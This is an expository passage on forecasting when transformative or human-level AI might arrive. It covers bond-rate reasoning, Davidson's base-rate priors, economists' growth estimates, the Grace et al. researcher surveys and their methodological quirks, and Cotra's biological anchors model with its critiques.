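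The rate on a 30-year loan is roughly the average of the yearly rates. If everyone were sure of 20 ordinary years at 3% followed by ten years of explosive growth at 31%, the 30-year rate would be (20 × 3% + 10 × 31%) / 30 = 12.3%. In early 2023, 30-year American government bonds paid a real rate of about 1.5%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or markets were radically underestimating how soon it would come.

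Investors could also think that the boom was possible but unlikely. Let p be the chance that it starts after 20 years. With the same ρ and θ, the price today of a bond that pays one dollar in 30 years is

e^(−0.3) × [(1 − p) × e^(−0.6) + p × e^(−3.4)]

The first term is impatience, and the terms in brackets give the value of an extra dollar without the boom and with it. The corresponding interest rates are:

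| Chance of the boom | 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 5.1% |
| 100% | 12.3% |

A 10% chance of explosive growth hardly changes the interest rate. A bond pays the same amount either way, but its owner would barely need the money if explosive growth had made them rich, so the bond's price depends mostly on the future without such growth. Low rates are therefore strong evidence that investors were not confident of explosive growth, but very weak evidence that they gave it less than a 10% chance. The equation is also rough, since even without explosive growth it gives a rate of 3%, twice what bonds actually paid.

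By 2025 the 30-year real rate had risen to about 2.5%. In the example, a 28% chance of the boom would raise the rate by one percentage point, but heavy government borrowing can do the same.

*Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth only brings more of the same goods, people have a reason to spend now. If it brings goods that nobody can buy today, such as treatments that add decades of life, people may want to save for those goods, and saving pushes interest rates down.

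A different motive, competition for wealth, pushes rates up. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which AI takes over workers' jobs and the income from that work goes to households in proportion to their wealth when AI arrives. In the model, competition for wealth before then raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it. If Maresca's assumption about who gets the income is right, low rates are better evidence against imminent AI than the simple equation suggests. The assumption is hard to check because nobody knows how societies would divide the income.

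### Davidson's base rates

Forecasting from a base rate requires even less information than forecasting from bond prices. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson asked what someone should believe about AGI if they knew only when serious research began and that it had not yet succeeded. Davidson was a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, not an economist, but he too deliberately ignored what AI systems could do.

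Davidson treated each year since 1956 as one attempt to build AGI. Laplace's rule of succession, the classic formula for such cases, gives the next attempt a 1/(n + 2) chance of success after n failures. The first attempt would then have a 1/2 chance, and Davidson explained in Open Philanthropy's summary that nobody should have thought AGI was that likely to arrive in 1956. So he replaced the 2 with a larger number. If the chance in the first year is 1/300, the chance after n failures is 1/(300 + n).

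By the start of 2020 there had been 64 failures, so the chance for that year was 1/364. To find the chance of success by 2036, multiply the chances of failing in each of the 16 years from 2020 to 2035:

(363/364) × (364/365) × ... × (378/379) = 363/379 ≈ 95.8%

Nearly everything cancels, and the chance of success is 16/379, or 4.2%. Other starting points give quite different answers:

| First-year chance | Attempts start in 1956 | Attempts start in 2000 |
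|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 4.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 11.9% |
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 19.8% | 43.2% |

The estimate depends heavily on the first-year chance, which has the least evidence behind it. Davidson based it on comparisons with other ambitious research goals. If that chance is low, the starting date matters little, because a few dozen years of failure barely change an estimate that was already low. He also tried counting attempts by the amount of research or computing instead of by calendar year, which raises the probability because both were growing quickly. His central estimate was about 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

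Critics doubt that the first-year chance means anything, since AGI would result from accumulated work and nobody made a separate attempt at it in 1956. The method also ignores evidence of progress in AI, which is a bigger problem for anyone who uses it alone. If 2026 ends without AGI, there will have been 71 failures, with nine years left before 2036. The 1/300 calculation then gives a chance of 9/379, or 2.4%. So the estimate nearly halves over the seven years in which AI went from writing passable paragraphs to proving famous conjectures. Davidson meant his figure as a starting point for people to adjust by what they knew about AI, and anyone who has seen the progress of those seven years would need to adjust it a lot.

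### How much growth economists expect from AI

Since 2023 more economists have estimated AI's effect on productivity, which is easier to check than the date of AGI. Daron Acemoglu of MIT made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied three numbers: the share of work that AI could affect (about 20%), the share of that work that firms could profitably automate within ten years (23%), and the average cost saving (about 14%).

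0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 ≈ 0.0066

Productivity would therefore be about 0.66% higher after ten years, which adds less than a tenth of a percentage point to growth each year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same framework that year with their own reading of the evidence, and got a median of 0.68 percentage points a year, ten times as much. Such gaps arise easily because the framework multiplies its inputs together. For example, values of 50%, 50% and 30% give a ten-year gain of 7.5%.

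Acemoglu's second number is the weakest. It comes from a study of computer vision, where a firm often has to pay for a custom system, and language models are much cheaper to put to new uses. His calculation also counts only savings on work people already do, so it omits most of what AI might add by speeding up research, the effect that could make growth accelerate. His estimate may still be right for the decade, since firms can be slow to use the AI they have.

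Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute questioned 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* that the median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and American economic growth of 2.5% a year. Standard growth forecasts were 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

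At 2.5% growth an economy doubles in 28 years, compared with 35 years at 2.0%. The extra half a percentage point would raise real interest rates by about the same amount if θ is 1, so these forecasts are consistent with bond yields at the time. The forecast growth is far slower than Hanson's doubling in two weeks. Employees of AI companies gave the same median as academic economists, so the low figure is not simply a result of economists knowing too little about AI.

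Karger and colleagues also asked what would happen if AI progressed rapidly and surpassed people at many mental and physical tasks. Semafor's *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (2026) reports that under the fastest scenarios growth could reach levels not seen since the Second World War, while a smaller share of adults would be working or looking for work. Most respondents thus expected even very capable AI to produce a strong but historically familiar boom, far below the 30% growth in the interest-rate example.

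## AI researchers answering surveys, from 1972 to the present

People who publish a date for human-level AI decide for themselves whether to make a prediction and what event to date. In a survey, the organizers decide whom to ask and what to ask about, so they can include researchers who would never publish a prediction and ask everyone the same question.

Survey estimates depend heavily on who is asked. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a group of mostly junior AI professionals, with views common among people who worry about AI safety. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. When Grace and colleagues surveyed published AI researchers in 2023, the combined estimate was 2047.

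Surveys of ordinary researchers are limited because few respondents have studied the question. In the 2023 survey, only 7.6% said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people.

### Michie's poll and its duplicate

The oldest known survey about human-level AI is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists. Donald Michie published the answers as a graph in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (*Nature*, 1973), where he described the respondents as working in machine intelligence or close to it. Of the respondents, 27% expected a computer with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and about 42% later than that.

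The median answer was 50 years, or 2022. Grace (2015) notes in *Michie and overoptimism* that the form seems to have offered only five choices, so people who expected human-level AI in 35 years may have rounded up to 50. The real median could therefore have been well before 2022. By the standard of HLMI, everyone who answered 50 years or less was too early, but the largest group, who answered more than 50 years, may still be right.

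Michie wrote that nobody had an objective basis for predicting the rate of progress, and that he could only record "samples of subjective opinion" in the poll. He thought that complete but very primitive working models of intelligence were not far off, but did not say how long it would take to get from there to human level. He considered generalizing from examples the most central ability, and it was also the one researchers understood least.

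The dates in a second survey from the period probably come from the same answers, so they may not be independent confirmation. *Forecasting and Assessing the Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) reports a Delphi study of AI's possible products and their social effects. It also includes a table of dates for human-level AI, which MIRI's collection of forecasts lists as a separate survey. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* concludes that the table appears to show Michie's data again.

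Grace knew of no other survey about human-level AI from the next three decades. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed several groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), the online version of a paper from 2016, gives the median answers as a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Their target, a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", is much easier to reach than HLMI, which covers every task.

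### Whom Grace and colleagues asked

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the largest series of surveys, with editions in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. For the 2022 edition, her team wrote to a random half of the researchers who published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences. They got 738 responses (17%).

In 2023 they tried to reach everyone who had published the year before at any of six leading conferences and journals. They collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Of these addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people responded:

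2,778 / 18,459 ≈ 15%

This response rate is not unusual. An analysis of 199 surveys suggests that a survey with more than 20,000 invitations typically gets a response rate of about 10%. A low response rate distorts the results only if the people who answer differ from those who do not, and Grace's team took several steps to prevent that. They offered $50 to one trial group and nothing to another, found that the first group responded substantially more often, and then offered payment to everyone. They also described the topic in the invitation only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid drawing extra responses from people with strong fears or hopes about AI.

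They also looked up details about people who had not responded. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, researchers who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely to respond as the average invitee. This group expected HLMI earlier than others, so a representative sample would probably have given a slightly earlier date.

More responses would not remove one possible bias. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. That optimism may be part of why they work in it.

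### How three answers become a curve

Half the respondents gave a year for each of three fixed probabilities, and the other half gave a probability for each of three fixed years. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) lists the raw answers from 2023. The table shows the median answer to each question, for machines doing all tasks (HLMI) and for machines doing all occupations, which the survey calls full automation of labor.

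| Question | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

(The mismatch between 40 and 50 years began as a mistake in an earlier edition. Grace and colleagues kept it so that they could compare the editions.)

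To combine such answers, Grace and colleagues first turned each person's three points into a gamma distribution, a smooth curve set by two numbers, its shape and its scale. They chose the numbers that minimized the squared gaps between the curve and the person's answers. For somebody who answered 5, 20 and 50 years for HLMI, a curve with a shape of 1.5 and a scale of 17 years gives probabilities of 10%, 50% and 88% at those points, very close to the person's 10%, 50% and 90%.

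A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't pass through every set of three points, and some of the fits are bad. Adamczewski found that one respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, multiplying the odds by 777. But when he used curves that pass through all three points instead, the combined forecast hardly changed, because most of the original fits were acceptable.

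The way of combining the curves matters more. For each year, Grace and colleagues took the mean of everyone's probabilities. Suppose that three people answer as follows:

| | Person A | Person B | Person C | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance by 2040 | 2% | 10% | 90% | 34% | 10% |
| Chance by 2100 | 20% | 95% | 100% | 72% | 95% |

The mean of the answers gives a wider spread of dates than the median, because one confident person raises it in the early years and one doubter holds it down in the later years. Adamczewski found this pattern in every set of answers he compared. He preferred the median, but had very little confidence that it was the better choice.

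Averaging the years themselves would not work. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, so one "never" among a hundred answers would add a million years to the average.

### The results from 2016 to 2023

These are the years in which the combined curves reach 50%:

| Survey | All tasks (HLMI) | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
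| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The forecast date for HLMI moved by only one year between 2016 and 2022. It then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, during which ChatGPT was released. The larger pool of respondents in 2023 doesn't explain the change, because those who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the two conferences surveyed in 2022, gave answers very similar to everyone else's.

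Forecasts for particular tasks changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys had 32 tasks in common, such as folding laundry and writing a good high school history essay. On average, the even-odds date for these tasks moved one year earlier, though for 11 of them it moved later. For 15 of the 18 tasks that were also in the 2016 survey, the forecasts were later than in 2016.

It seems odd that researchers moved their date for HLMI earlier while moving their dates for many individual tasks later. Part of the explanation is that predicted dates can pass. If researchers in 2016 expected AI to do a task by 2021, and those surveyed in 2023 think it still can't, their new date has to be later. Grace and colleagues also kept all the old tasks in the survey, even any that they might have judged AI could already do. But this cannot explain why the date for HLMI moved 13 times as far as the date for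 the average task between 2022 and 2023. Perhaps ChatGPT changed respondents' general impression of AI more than their view of any one task.

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers a version of Hanson's question, about how much of the distance to human-level ability their own area had covered. Extrapolating the answers at a constant rate gave a median projection of 19 years, or 2042, close to the direct answer for HLMI and centuries earlier than Hanson's result. Most respondents (60%) said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area, which a constant rate does not account for.

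In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran a separate survey in which the median estimate for machines that can do almost all the tasks people do was 2060, according to *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). That is close to the 2016 and 2022 results, but Zhang's team had changed the definition of HLMI and the wording of many questions, so AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) treats much of the 2019 data as not directly comparable.

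### All tasks and all occupations

The strangest result in these surveys is that the date for machines doing all occupations was between 69 and 104 years later than the date for all tasks. The two dates should be about the same. An occupation is made up of tasks, or is itself a complex task, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every job, or be close to it.

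Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so differences between respondents do not explain the gap. The questions differed in two other ways. Only those about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone thinking about tasks in general. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap.

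Respondents probably did not really expect jobs to survive long after machines could do every task. Grace and colleagues also asked them how likely AI was to be vastly better than people at all professions within 30 years of HLMI, and the median answer was 60%. People who believe that can hardly expect machines to take 69 years after HLMI to become merely better at every job.

Writers can also make the gap between forecasts for HLMI and for full automation of labor look more reasonable than it is. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports the gap but uses Müller and Bostrom's definition of HLMI, machines that can do most professions about as well as a typical person. Full automation of labor should come later than HLMI defined that way.

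Adamczewski checked which of the two dates people repeat. Among the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey, seven gave a date. Six of them gave only the date for tasks, one gave both, and none gave only the much later date for occupations. He suggests pooling the answers to both questions, with equal weight, into a single forecast:

| | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
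|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Adamczewski's pooled median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His calculation gives 2110 for even odds on occupations, where the published figure is 2116.)

Pooling the answers makes it harder for writers to pick the date they like. But if the same people would answer 2047 to one question and 2116 to another with nearly the same meaning, a date between the two is not necessarily closer to what they believe.

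### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

In the 2023 survey, the estimated date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) differed by 17 years depending on whether researchers were asked for years or for probabilities. Those who were given fixed years and asked for probabilities gave answers that implied later dates, as they had in the 2016 and 2022 surveys.

In Adamczewski's example, which concerns retail salespeople, the half of the sample who were given years and asked for probabilities put the median chance that machines could do the job by 2043 at 50%. Among those who were given probabilities and asked for years, about 85% named a year before 2043 for a 50% chance, so the first group's median answer would have been unusually cautious in the second.

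One possible reason is that asking for probabilities by fixed years makes it easy to dismiss an event. Someone who finds the full automation of labor absurd can write 0% three times, and the median answer for the next ten years was 0%. A respondent who receives fixed probabilities must name the years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance, or else write "never". This may lead people to take the possibility more seriously, but it may also push them into dates they don't believe, so the effect does not show which version gets closer to their real opinion.

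### How firmly researchers hold these opinions

Respondents gave different dates depending on how the question was worded, which suggests that many had no settled view of when machines will outperform people and worked out an answer on the spot. Few of them had thought extensively about the subject, which fits this explanation. Adamczewski notes that a purist could call the experts' opinion "undefined or unstable".

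The respondents also disagreed widely with one another. On the pooled question about tasks and occupations, a quarter gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. The narrow band around the average curve in the published graphs shows how precisely Grace and colleagues know the average, not how closely the respondents agreed. It would get narrower with more respondents even if they disagreed just as much.

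Grace and colleagues accept most of this criticism. They write that if unimportant changes in wording have large effects, even the combined answer to any one question is not an accurate guide, so they keep asking the questions in several ways and publish the differences. They defend the surveys by noting that the average of many noisy guesses can be fairly accurate in other settings, and that AI researchers know the technology and how it has developed. AI Impacts adds that guessing is unavoidable, because a government deciding whether to regulate a technology or rush it forward relies on some view of the future. It argues that the guesses of thousands of fairly well-informed people are often better than the unstated guess of whoever makes the decision.

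The argument about averages is the weakest part of this defense. Averaging removes errors that scatter in both directions, but a question's wording moves a whole group's answers the same way, so adding respondents would not reduce that error. AI Impacts' point about policy is stronger, but it supports consulting the surveys rather than relying on a date such as 2047. AI Impacts itself calls the forecasts rough estimates.

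The surveys are better evidence of how opinion changes than of when HLMI will arrive. Any bias from a question's wording should be similar each time, so comparing two editions removes much of it. The move toward earlier dates between 2022 and 2023 was large enough to show up despite the effect of wording. In 2022 the combined estimate for both groups put HLMI 37 years away. In 2023 even the respondents asked about fixed years, who gave the later dates, put it 34 years away.

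### Surveys since 2023

AI Impacts ran a fourth edition of its survey in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that the results were "coming soon", but it had still not announced them on its blog in May 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November on a newer survey of AI researchers, in which more than half favored slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The closest recent comparison on dates is the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose median estimate for a strict version of AGI was 2050, assuming it arrives this century.

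The answers from 2023 may no longer reflect what researchers believe. Todd (2026) scored recent forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that progress had been faster than AI experts expected. Most of that progress came after the 2023 answers. The respondents moved their date by 13 years after the events of 2022 and 2023, and they have seen much larger advances since.

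## Research institutes: biological anchors and compute trends

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated how much computing power it takes to run a mind. During the 2010s it became clear that training one would take far more. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model in 2020, needs about 3.5 × 10¹¹ arithmetic operations to produce one token (a word or part of a word). Training it took about 3 × 10²³, nearly a trillion times as many. The hardware to run a human-level system could therefore exist for years before anyone could afford to train one. For this reason, forecasters began to estimate training compute, the total number of operations used in training.

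The best-known estimate came from Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk and wanted to know how soon the risk might arrive. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI). She meant a model whose copies would raise economic growth from about 3% a year to about 30%.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why Cotra focused on computation. A lack of computing power had held back older methods, as the 2012 image-recognition contest showed. Computation is also easy to measure, whereas data and ideas have no standard unit.

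### How much computation training would take

Cotra took her estimate of the brain's speed from a study by her colleague Joseph Carlsmith. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between nerve cells, and a signal crosses each one between 0.1 and 2 times a second. If each signal is equivalent to 1 to 100 operations, the brain performs very roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second. Cotra used 10¹⁵, ten times Moravec's figure. She assumed a transformative model would need 10¹⁶, ten times as many as the brain, because human designs tend to be less efficient than natural ones.

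She then needed the cost of training a model of that size. Judging by existing neural networks, it would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Her formula was:

training compute = operations per second × seconds per example × number of examples

(A second here means the time the model needs to take in as much as a person does in one second.) Cotra estimated from published experiments that a model ten times larger needs about six times as many examples.

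The hardest quantity to estimate was the number of seconds per example, which she called the effective horizon length. It is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, a second may be enough. For learning a difficult new skill from scratch, each example might last months. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible. To see how much this matters, suppose the model needs one example per parameter and each example lasts 30 seconds:

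10¹⁶ × 30 × (3 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 10³² operations

If each example lasts eight hours instead, the answer is about 10³⁵.

Cotra also tried three other biological anchors:

- **Lifetime.** A brain running at 10¹⁵ operations a second for a billion seconds, or 32 years, performs 10²⁴ operations. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, "somewhat arbitrarily", because AI learns much less efficiently than children do. GPT-3 had already read about a hundred human lifetimes' worth of text.
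- **Evolution.** Nervous systems have existed for about 10¹⁶ seconds. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average one computed about as fast as a nematode worm, at 10⁴ operations a second. The product is 10⁴¹.
- **Genome.** The model runs at the same speed as in the neural network calculation, but it has only as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, and each example lasts a long time.

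Cotra also ruled out training requirements below 10²³ operations and reduced the probability of those up to 10²⁷. DeepMind had already used about 10²³ operations, at a cost of around $1 million, to train AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft II*. If that much computation were enough to train a system that could transform the economy, some company would probably have trained one already.

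She settled on these weights using her own judgement. The medians come from Epoch AI's summary of her results, and all assume the algorithms of 2020.

| Anchor | Median training compute | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
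| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | | 10% |

### When somebody could pay for it

The other half of the forecast is how much computation a developer can afford:

affordable compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Cotra's model includes algorithmic efficiency because better methods get the same result from fewer operations. Multiplying the number of operations by this efficiency gives effective compute, which Cotra measured as the number of operations 2020 algorithms would need for the same result.

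For 2025 Cotra assumed a training run costing $1 billion, at 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar, or 4 × 10²⁶ operations before counting any improvement in algorithms. That was close to the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train xAI's Grok 4, probably the largest training run behind any model released in 2025. Forecasters in a 2022 tournament did much worse, with a median forecast of $35 million for the most expensive run. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares the tournament's results with Cotra's.

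Cotra expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025, doubling about every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. She expected the price of computation to halve every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years.

The probability of transformative AI by a given year is then the chance that a developer can afford the required compute by that year. Cotra spread each anchor over many orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so the probability rises along a smooth curve. If each anchor were a single number, the probability would rise in steps, to 5% when 10²⁸ became affordable, 25% at 10³², 35% at 10³³ and 65% at 3 × 10³⁴. Her forecast was about an 8% chance by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid sounding too precise.

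Strictly, this is the date when the training run becomes affordable, but somebody would still have to carry it out. Cotra thought the model overstated the near-term chances, because of obstacles such as regulation, and understated the long-term chances, because researchers would probably find other ways to reach the same goal.

### Cotra's revisions

Cotra's *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022) gave a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050. Her median had moved to 2040.

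The main reason was that she now required less of the model. She had been imagining one that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially scientific research. She now thought it would be enough to automate most of the work of AI research, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. If AI researchers would need ten years to build an automated scientist, automated AI researchers that made them ten times faster would cut that to one year. It also seemed possible for a model to learn programming from short examples, which made the anchors requiring less compute more likely.

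More recently, Cotra gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032 of a milestone considerably weaker than transformative AI. Her 2020 model had put the chances of transformative AI by those dates at about 5% and 10%, so comparing the two forecasts exaggerates how much she changed her mind.

People also came to treat her original median as the view of her employer, Open Philanthropy. In a discussion under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, one participant with inside knowledge agrees that about 30 years fairly summarizes the foundation's view around 2020, but points out that its other studies disagreed. Davidson's base rates suggested a later date, and his subsequent model of AI research suggested an earlier one.

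### A small change in a growth rate

Because the model extrapolates exponential growth over many orders of magnitude, its forecast depends heavily on the growth rate. Suppose that spending, operations per dollar and algorithmic efficiency each double every two and a half years, close to what Cotra assumed. Effective compute then grows by a factor of 2^(3/2.5) ≈ 2.3 each year, or 0.36 orders of magnitude. If it grows 12-fold each year instead, it gains 1.1 orders of magnitude a year.

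| Gap between affordable and required compute | Years to close it at 0.36 orders a year | Years at 1.1 orders a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 orders of magnitude | 14 | 5 |
| 8 orders | 22 | 7 |
| 10 orders | 28 | 9 |

A forecaster facing a gap of ten orders of magnitude in 2025 would expect to close it in 2053 at the slower rate and in 2034 at the faster one. A thousandfold error in the biological anchor, or three orders of magnitude, changes the date by eight years at the slower rate and by less than three at the faster one.

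### How fast compute has grown

Estimates of how fast training compute grows depend on the period measured. In "AI and Compute" (2018), OpenAI calculated that the computation used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a growth rate of 11.5 times a year. Epoch AI later concluded that this was too fast, and that the trend was already breaking down when OpenAI published it. Epoch's own estimate is four to five times a year. Over eight years, OpenAI's rate would multiply compute by about 300 million, while a rate of 4.5 times a year would multiply it by about 170,000.

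Even the lower figure is much faster than Cotra expected after 2025. John Crox collected the newer measurements in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025):

| Growth factor per year | Cotra, after 2025 | Measured, up to about 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the largest run | 1.3–1.4 | 2.5 |
| Operations per dollar | 1.3 | 1.35–1.6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3–1.4 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 2.3–2.5 | About 12 |

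The measured factors multiply to slightly less than the total because developers also trained for longer, which Cotra left out.

Cotra said she had spent the least time on algorithms. She relied mainly on a 2020 OpenAI study in which Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown retrained image-recognition systems until they matched the winner of the 2012 contest. By 2019 this took 44 times less computation, a halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers could work directly on a benchmark but could not yet measure whether a new method reduced the computation needed to train transformative AI. Transformative AI might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. In 2022 a commenter on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* told her that newer data suggested algorithms were doubling in efficiency every year.

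Later estimates put progress in language models at a still faster rate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar estimates, in which the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. They come from Epoch AI, from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, who was guessing, and from Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*. Gundlach and colleagues started from the falling price of using AI, looking only at open models to exclude price cuts caused by competition. They then removed the effect of cheaper hardware, which left an improvement of about threefold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) instead compares how two families of models improve with training compute, and estimates about 3.5-fold a year.

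The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because any measure of algorithmic progress depends on the task and level of performance chosen. Some improvements also save much more computation in large models than in small ones, so part of the apparently steady progress in algorithms may come from developers building larger models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that, among models from 2023 to 2025, the computation needed to reach an existing level of ability fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Progress at the frontier is a different quantity, because a developer who is catching up, unlike the first to reach a given level, knows that it is achievable and can often train on a stronger model's answers.

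### Does biology constrain the answer?

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in a 2021 essay, which Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* reviews. He argued that the amount of computation a brain uses is almost no guide to how much an AI needs, because that depends on the AI's algorithms, which need not resemble the brain's. He thought better ideas could reduce the requirement by any amount, and that without the right ideas no affordable amount of computation would be enough.

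Yudkowsky tested Cotra's treatment of algorithms with the game of Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo reached professional level around 2016. If better algorithms halve the computation needed every two and a half to three years, researchers in 2006 should have been able to match AlphaGo with 8 to 16 times as much computing power. That is hard to believe, because they were only just learning how to train networks with many layers. Better algorithms let researchers do something new, rather than do something they already could with less computation.

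DeepMind's Chinchilla study exposed a related weakness in 2022. It found that developers had been training models that were too large on too little data, so they could get better results from the same computation. That should bring transformative AI closer, but it pointed to a later date in Cotra's calculation. She had fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain, and a model of that size now seemed to need more data. A commenter on her update objected that more efficient training could not sensibly delay anything. The reply was that it could if the brain's size is a good guide to the size an AI needs, but that assumes the point Yudkowsky disputed.

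Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, accepted most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he treats the result as an upper bound on the date. Training one enormous model with 2020 methods is a brute-force route to transformative AI, so if it would work by about 2050, a cleverer route could only be quicker. This is a good argument against the view that human-level AI must be centuries away. It does not justify the 8% chance by 2030, because a method that ignores cleverer routes cannot show that an early date is unlikely.

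Neither side has been proven fully right. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) argues that progress since 2020 has come mostly from more computation and gradual improvements, as Cotra expected, and that no method has changed as radically as Yudkowsky had in mind. The largest surprise, which Cotra's model did not include, was that AI systems improved when they spent more computation reasoning before they answered. Yudkowsky nevertheless expected AI sooner than 2050. He reasoned that either existing methods would work early or researchers would find better ones, and so far the existing methods have been enough.

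### Which inputs were wrong

According to Astral Codex Ten, Cotra's date was too late mainly because she put algorithmic progress at about 30% a year when it was closer to 200%. Image recognition was a poor guide to progress at the frontier because it was by then an easy problem on which researchers had already made the simplest improvements. Her estimates of spending and the price of computation were close, according to the post.

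That is fair to her forecast for 2025 but not to the growth she expected afterwards. At 0.36 orders of magnitude a year, the ten-order gap closes in 28 years. Raising only algorithmic progress to threefold a year shortens that to 14 years, and raising only the growth of physical computation to 4.5-fold a year shortens it to 13. Cotra's slowdown could still happen, but there was little sign of it in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the total computing power of the Google AI chips shipped by their manufacturer, Broadcom, doubled between the second and third quarters.

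Some critics had spotted the problem years earlier. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed that the model looked complicated but depended on a few growth rates. He questioned the rate for algorithms, although his main complaint was about the price of hardware. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, Marius Hobbhahn put his own numbers into Cotra's model and got a median of 2030 or earlier for AGI. He also thought the model understated the uncertainty because it used single values for growth rates that nobody knew well. Cotra had let readers change those rates, but her published curve did not include her uncertainty about them.

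A commenter at Astral Codex Ten doubts that one bad number explains so much. In her 2022 update, Cotra made about five changes that brought her date forward, and none of them was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Because so many inputs can be adjusted, correcting one and getting a date that seems right today is weak evidence that the others were correct. In a comment highlighted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*, David Schneider-Joseph questions the estimate of how much less efficient AI is than the brain. That estimate drew on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, among others.

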